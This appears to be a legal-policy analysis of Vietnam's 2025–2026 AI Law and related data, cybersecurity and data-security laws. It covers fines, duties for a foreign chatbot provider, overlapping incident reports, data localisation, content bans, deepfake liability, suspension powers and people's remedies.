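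Vietnam's general limits on administrative fines suggest that fines under the AI Law will be far smaller than the 2% fine in the example, which would be more than 200 times the current maximum for an organisation. Báo Văn Hóa's *Phạt hành chính có thể tăng lên 1,5 tỉ đồng* (2026) puts that maximum at 2 billion dong, well under US$100,000, and reports a proposal to raise it to 3 billion.

In November 2026 the Government issued Decree No. 401/2026/ND-CP on penalties in the digital technology industry. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) reports maximum fines of 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million for organisations, both less than US$10,000. The offences it describes include failing to supply data to the industry's database and unlawfully obstructing the production of hardware or software. Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh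 vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) says the fines take effect on 22 December 2026. Its keywords include AI violations, but that is weak evidence that the decree covers duties under the AI Law. The AI Law replaced the AI provisions of the Digital Technology Industry Law, so a company that fails to notify the ministry about a chatbot cannot assume that these maximum fines apply.

Other consequences may be worse for a company than a fine. The authorities can also suspend a wrongly classified system, and Article 28 requires them to publish inspection findings and penalty decisions.

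### Example: a foreign chatbot

Suppose a company in Singapore with no Vietnamese office launches a chatbot that can also make images, for customers in Vietnam, after Decree 142 takes effect. The chatbot is not on the high-risk list, but it is medium-risk because users could mistake its output for human work.

| Duty | Draft decree of February 2026 | Decree 142 and the AI Law |
|---|---|---|
| Local contact point | Required, because of the "foreign element" | Not required |
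| Classification dossier | Required before launch | Required before launch; may use equivalent international documentation |
| Notification to the ministry | Before launch | Before launch |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Required | Required |
| Marking images | Watermark or equivalent that ordinary editing cannot easily remove | Machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or metadata |
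| Serious incidents | Preliminary report within 72 hours, by both provider and deployer | Preliminary report within 72 hours if urgent and uncontrolled, otherwise five working days |
| Conformity assessment | Not required | Not required |

The company mainly saves the cost of a contact point. It still has to prepare the dossier and notify the ministry, and it has no transition period for a new medium-risk system. In February, BSA asked for a transition period of at least 12 to 18 months from the publication of the implementing rules. If the company itself publishes realistic imitations of people or events, it may also count as a deployer and have to label them visibly.

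Irie and colleagues point out a more basic uncertainty. The decree covers foreigners "engaging in AI-related activities in Vietnam" but does not specify whether this includes a company that serves Vietnamese customers directly from abroad. The draft law of 6 October 2025, *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao v2.0* (2025), had expressly covered foreign companies whose activities affected users in Vietnam, wherever the companies operated. The final wording is less clear, though supplying an AI system is one of the activities the law regulates. The Singaporean company would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

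### Vietnamese startups and the help on offer

Vietnamese companies have the same duties as foreign ones, apart from those specific to foreign providers. Le reports that the high-risk criteria raised fears of delay, paperwork, slower innovation and lower profits. Nguyen Duc Lam, the policy adviser in Hanoi, replied that startups should look beyond risk classification to the support the law offers.

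Some of that support reduces the cost of compliance. Under Article 25, startups and small and medium-sized firms are to get free template documents, self-assessment tools, training and advice, and help with conformity assessment costs. A startup with a medium-risk chatbot would benefit from the templates but not from the assessment subsidy, because it needs no assessment. Vouchers for computing power, shared data and Vietnamese language models may save it more money, but they help with building products rather than with compliance.

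The national AI development fund is also mainly for development and does not shorten compliance dossiers. Its priorities under Article 22 are infrastructure, core technology, AI businesses and training. The fund may accept the risks of research and pay out without waiting for the next budget year, which suits startups better than ordinary public spending.

The regulatory sandbox could reduce companies' compliance duties. Under Article 21, the authorities may use the results of a supervised trial to recognise a conformity assessment or to waive, reduce or adjust other requirements. But companies must apply, and VCI Legal stresses that any relief applies only within the approved trial and does not permit them to sell the product. Trials fall into three levels, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, approves those with the highest data or security risks. These can include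 trials that use children's data, so a startup testing a learning app may find the sandbox slower than ordinary compliance.

Officials have answered the wider complaint by describing the rules as proportionate. When the law took effect, the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, said it was meant to enable development as well as manage risks (Hạo Thiên, *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect*). On 20 August 2026, Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam strengthens legal framework to promote AI cooperation and investment* (2026) reported a meeting between BSA and Nguyễn Khắc Lịch, head of the ministry's department for digital technology and AI. Lịch said rules should match the risks of different systems, and encouraged investment in research, training and data centres. BSA welcomed the risk-based approach but asked for closer consultation on overlapping data rules. Both sides agreed to name contact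 points and share information, but the report mentions no promise to change Decree 142.

Neither the critics nor the Government appears to have published measured compliance costs. BSA's February submission and the American groups' May letter describe burdens and delays, and Le describes local companies' fears, but none of them gives figures. Even a few figures would help, such as the hours a startup spends on a medium-risk dossier or the price of an outside assessment. Until someone collects them, the claim that compliance costs too much is plausible for small providers of high-risk systems but much weaker for a large company with a medium-risk chatbot.

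## Do the AI, data and cybersecurity laws together give the state too much control over online content?

The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees the AI Law, but the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, enforces most of the rules on personal data and unlawful online content. Together these laws give the police very broad control over what people post, with few independent checks. Most of that control comes from the Cybersecurity Law, and the AI Law adds only a little.

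### One data leak, three laws

When the National Assembly of Vietnam considered the AI bill on 21 November 2025, its Committee on Science, Technology and Environment warned about overlaps with other laws. It wanted clearer boundaries between the bill and the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation, the Data Law and the Digital Technology Industry Law. But it also asked for new rules on training and internal testing, which could have created more overlaps.

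The final law removed one overlap by repealing the AI provisions of the Digital Technology Industry Law, but it left others. For example, Article 7 bans unlawful data use, so a company that trains a model on unlawfully collected medical records breaks at least two laws.

If a company in Hanoi runs a chatbot that scans customers' faces at login, and a hacker copies the scans and conversations, the company may have to report the theft three times. The table compares the AI Law and Decree 142 with the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025) and *Law on Cybersecurity* (2025).

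| Law | When the company must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Law | The theft is a serious incident in an AI system | The authorities, through the national AI portal | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise five working days |
| Personal Data Protection Law | The violation may harm security, or someone's life, health, honour, dignity or property | The data protection agency in the Ministry of Public Security | 72 hours |
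| Cybersecurity Law | The company detects a violation of cybersecurity law on its system | The cybersecurity force in the Ministry of Public Security | Article 12 gives no number of hours |

The theft would probably count as a serious incident because, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, Decree 142 covers "serious infringements of rights and interests". But if the hacker took the data from an ordinary billing database, the company could argue that the AI system was not involved.

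After a leak of biometric or location data, the company must also notify the people affected within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Key developments in personal data protection under Decree 356*. If it cannot reach them individually, it must publish a notice online.

Neither the AI Law nor the Personal Data Protection Law lets one incident report count for the others, even though two of the three reports go to the same ministry. But a company that has done an impact assessment under the Personal Data Protection Law does not have to repeat it under other data laws. A similar rule for incident reports would save work, and customers would probably lose nothing.

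The company may also need a licence. *Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime* (Shivhare, Lee and Paulger, 2025) describes a licensing rule for "personal data processing services", which include the use of personal data in AI. The head of the licensed company's data processing department must be a Vietnamese citizen who lives permanently in Vietnam. It is less clear whether a company that handles only its own customers' data "provides" such a service.

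### Storing data in Vietnam

The removal of data localisation from the AI bill was only a partial victory for foreign companies. Dinh (2025) reported in *Vietnam pairs first AI law with sweeping digital, IP and cybersecurity reforms* that the revised Cybersecurity Law, which the Assembly passed on the same day as the AI Law, kept strict localisation rules.

Article 25 of the Cybersecurity Law covers companies that provide internet and "value-added" online services in Vietnam and process their users' personal data. They must store that data in Vietnam for a period set by the Government. Foreign companies must also open a branch or representative office. A Singaporean company with a medium-risk chatbot may therefore need an office in Vietnam, even though the AI Law does not require it to have a local contact point. The law's definitions do not cover "value-added services", so there is some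 doubt about whether Article 25 applies to a chatbot that is not part of a larger platform.

The storage rule does not itself forbid companies from keeping a second copy abroad. The Personal Data Protection Law allows transfers out of Vietnam if the company files an impact assessment within 60 days of the first transfer. The Ministry of Public Security can ask a company to suspend transfers if the ministry finds the data is being used in ways that may harm defence or national security.

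Localisation also affects free expression, because the police can more easily obtain data from a company with an office in Vietnam. Under Article 25, companies must give the police cybersecurity force information about users within 24 hours of a request, or within three hours in an emergency that threatens national security or human life. The police can make the request by telephone.

### The Law on Data Security

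Báo Ảnh Việt Nam's *Kỳ họp thứ 2, Quốc hội khóa XVI* (2026) reports that the Assembly passed four national security laws on 20 November 2026. The Law on Data Security was probably one of them. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026), and sorts data into five levels by the damage an incident could cause.

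The AI rules start with Level 3 data, which includes information whose exposure could seriously harm a person's lawful rights. Developers and deployers who use such data must obtain training data lawfully and prevent *data poisoning*, in which someone corrupts the data to change a system's behaviour. Systems that plan and make decisions on their own must keep security logs and allow people to stop them. If data poisoning directly threatens national security, the authorities may demand a correction within 72 hours or take emergency technical measures.

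The rules on sending data abroad also depend on the data's level. According to Viet Nam News' *NA to scrutinise laws on data security, e-identification and authentication* (2026), the draft that the Assembly debated on 4 November exempted Levels 1 and 2 from the procedures, let companies assess Level 3 transfers themselves, and required official approval for Levels 4 and 5. VietNamNet reports that under the final law, Level 5 data cannot leave the country unless the Prime Minister or another legal provision allows it.

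The overlap that worried the committee in 2025 has therefore grown. By July 2027, one AI service may need four separate risk classifications:

- The AI Law has three levels for AI systems.
- The Cybersecurity Law has five for information systems.
- The Law on Data Security has five for data.
- The Personal Data Protection Law requires companies to classify AI processing of personal data by risk, without fixing the number of levels in the law itself.

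### What people may not post

Article 7 of the AI Law bans the use of AI to create or spread falsified content capable of seriously harming national security, public order or social safety, even if no harm occurs. The Law on Data Security also bans misusing data, algorithms or AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security or public order. VietNamNet's summary of the second ban does not mention serious harm.

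The Cybersecurity Law covers much more. Among other things, it prohibits:

- insulting leaders, "great figures" or national heroes
- denying "revolutionary achievements"
- content that directly or indirectly harms the State's international reputation
- calls for a boycott that damage a company.

A true statement can fall into any of these four categories. For example, an accurate report about prison conditions could harm Vietnam's reputation abroad. The law also specifically bans using AI to create or post content it prohibits.

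The Cybersecurity Law weakens the limits in the AI Law. Suppose someone uses AI to make a song mocking a Communist Party leader and clearly labels it as AI-generated satire. The song is unlikely to count as falsified content that threatens security, but the police could still treat it as an insult to a leader under the Cybersecurity Law. Article 7 of the AI Law bans the use of AI for any act that other laws prohibit, so making the song could also break the AI Law, despite the label.

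Companies must remove unlawful content within 24 hours of a request from the police cybersecurity force, or within six hours in a national security emergency. The force can also require them to stop serving the people who posted it. Article 25 does not require a court order for either demand. Companies must also look for unlawful content themselves. Because the deadlines are so short, many companies will probably delete content before checking whether the request is justified, if they check at all.

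There is a good case for removing some content quickly. The Cybersecurity Law also covers scams, child sexual abuse and forged voices that damage someone's reputation, and a victim of a sexual deepfake should not have to wait weeks for a court. *Vietnam strengthens protection of human civil rights in cyberspace*, published by the state news agency's VietnamPlus, presents the 24-hour rule and the ban on illegal trade in personal data as protections for citizens. But the need to protect victims does not justify applying the same procedure to political criticism.

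The lawyers Thu Minh Le and Alex Do, whom Le quotes, contrast Vietnam's bans with the EU's more detailed list. They say the "intentional broadness" of the bans gives local authorities "extensive enforcement powers". They are right that the bans are broad, and the clearest example is the reference to any act prohibited by law. It is harder to show that the drafters chose broad wording to aid enforcement, because officials have defended the law's open wording as a way to keep up with technology.

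### Who is liable for an unlabelled deepfake?

Nguyen Duc Lam, the policy adviser in Hanoi, told Le that users, not OpenAI, would be responsible for "toxic content" they made with ChatGPT, as long as deepfakes had the correct labels. Le adds that a developer, provider or deployer could be liable if the AI company failed to label deepfakes properly.

The law is narrower, because its labelling duties fall on providers and deployers but not on developers. An advertising agency that publishes a realistic fake of a singer without a label breaks the rule on visible labels, but the company that supplied the software does not if the software's output carried the required mark. Someone who posts a deepfake for private, non-commercial reasons is not a deployer, although other bans may still apply.

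Jeff Nijsse, a senior lecturer at RMIT University in Hanoi, told Le that systems *capable* of generating political deepfakes or sexual images without consent violate the law's bans. His reading is broader than Article 7, which bans developing or providing AI for prohibited purposes, and most image generators have many lawful uses. The text better supports his point that liability is "very tricky" if users break a service's terms to make illegal content, because the law does not specify how strong a company's safeguards must be.

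Vietnam could already punish people over political deepfakes under its older laws on political speech, before the AI Law took effect. In December 2025, it sentenced Le Trung Khoa, a Vietnamese journalist based in Berlin, in absentia to 17 years in prison for posting "fabricated, distorted, and defamatory" content with the aim of opposing the State. According to Le, the indictment specifically cited deepfakes of Communist Party and government leaders. The AI Law mainly adds potential liability for the companies whose tools people use.

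### Suspending AI systems

After a serious incident, Article 12 of the AI Law allows the authorities to order a temporary suspension, recall or reassessment of an AI system "when necessary". Article 35 also allows them to suspend or shut down existing systems during the transition periods.

These powers make sense when a surgical robot injures a patient, but they could also affect speech, because a serious incident includes an event that poses a risk of significant harm to public order. If a chatbot repeatedly gave users instructions for organising an unauthorised protest, officials might call that a serious incident and suspend the chatbot. This example is hypothetical and rests on one possible reading of the text.

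Neither article limits the length of a suspension or requires a hearing or a court's approval. Article 31 requires officials' requests for information to be necessary and proportionate, but no similar requirement applies to suspensions. Adding one would still let officials act quickly when someone is in danger.

The Cybersecurity Law gives the state stronger powers, including the power to block information systems and revoke domain names. In a cybersecurity emergency, which includes online incitement that creates a risk of riots, the authorities can suspend network information services in particular areas or disconnect international gateways. The Prime Minister decides on emergencies or authorises the relevant minister to do so.

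### What human rights groups have criticised

Human rights groups do not appear to have directly criticised the AI Law in 2026. These groups include The 88 Project, Legal Initiatives for Vietnam, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, and Freedom House, which rates political freedom worldwide.

Their documented objections concern other rules, including older cybersecurity rules and Decree 147 of 2024, which requires social networks to verify their users' identities. They also object to Article 331 of the penal code, which punishes "abusing democratic freedoms" to harm the interests of the State or others.

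These criticisms are relevant to how the authorities may apply the AI Law, although they are not objections to it. The AI Law's ban on using AI for unlawful acts depends on what other laws prohibit. If those laws punish peaceful criticism, using AI to write that criticism is also unlawful.

The groups' silence is not approval. The older laws that already put activists in prison are a more urgent problem for them.

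### The official defence

When the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented the bill to the National Assembly, he said it would manage risks and protect national interests, human rights and digital sovereignty. When the law took effect, he told the Assembly that people must make the final decisions on matters important to society. Le quotes him as saying, "We can't let AI freely develop outside of a legal framework."

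Several provisions support this defence. Article 4 makes human rights and privacy basic principles, and Article 9 makes the effect on human rights a criterion for classifying risk. Article 27 keeps officials responsible for decisions they make with AI. A public body must also prepare an impact report if its system is high-risk or significantly affects human rights, and must publish it except for state secrets, business secrets and personal data.

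Article 4 also lists national interests and national security as basic principles, and it does not rank the principles. These aims rarely conflict for a medical system, but they often do when someone uses AI to criticise the Government.

### What can a person do about harm?

The laws give people remedies against companies. Suppose a bank's software automatically rejects a woman's loan application because it has confused her with another borrower. If the software is a high-risk system, the AI Law entitles her to compensation for damage even if the bank followed the rules. This liability does not depend on fault, although Rohit Kumar, who runs a company that helps others comply with AI rules, told Le that Vietnam's liability rules were fault-based. The exceptions are damage caused entirely by the victim's own intentional fault, and force majeure or a state of emergency, unless another law provides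 otherwise.

The Personal Data Protection Law also lets her see and correct her data, complain, sue and claim compensation. The bank needed her consent to use her credit information for scoring. Shivhare and colleagues add that companies must tell people about automated processing and explain the "operating principles of the algorithm". But neither law gives her an express right to have a person reconsider the bank's decision.

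People harmed by a hack can also claim compensation under Article 29 of the AI Law. The hacker must pay for the damage, and a provider or deployer whose fault let the hacker in is jointly liable. Joint liability helps victims because they can rarely find the hacker, but they may struggle to prove that a company was at fault. The law also requires the authorities to settle complaints, but sets no procedure or deadline.

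Remedies are much weaker when AI is used for national security. If the police use facial recognition solely for that purpose and it wrongly identifies a man as a suspect, he cannot rely on the AI Law's rules on compensation, human oversight or impact reports, because the law does not cover the system.

The Personal Data Protection Law still applies, but with large exceptions. The police can process a person's data without consent to prevent crime or respond to a security threat, and the person cannot then require them to delete it. The police can also refuse to show the person this data if doing so might harm national security. State agencies do not have to assess the impact of their data processing.

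He still has the general right to complain and sue, and the law requires agencies that process data without consent to have a way of handling feedback. The Cybersecurity Law also bans officials from abusing cybersecurity work to violate people's rights. But he would first have to find out that the police had used the system, and the data protection agency that would receive his complaint belongs to the ministry that runs the police.
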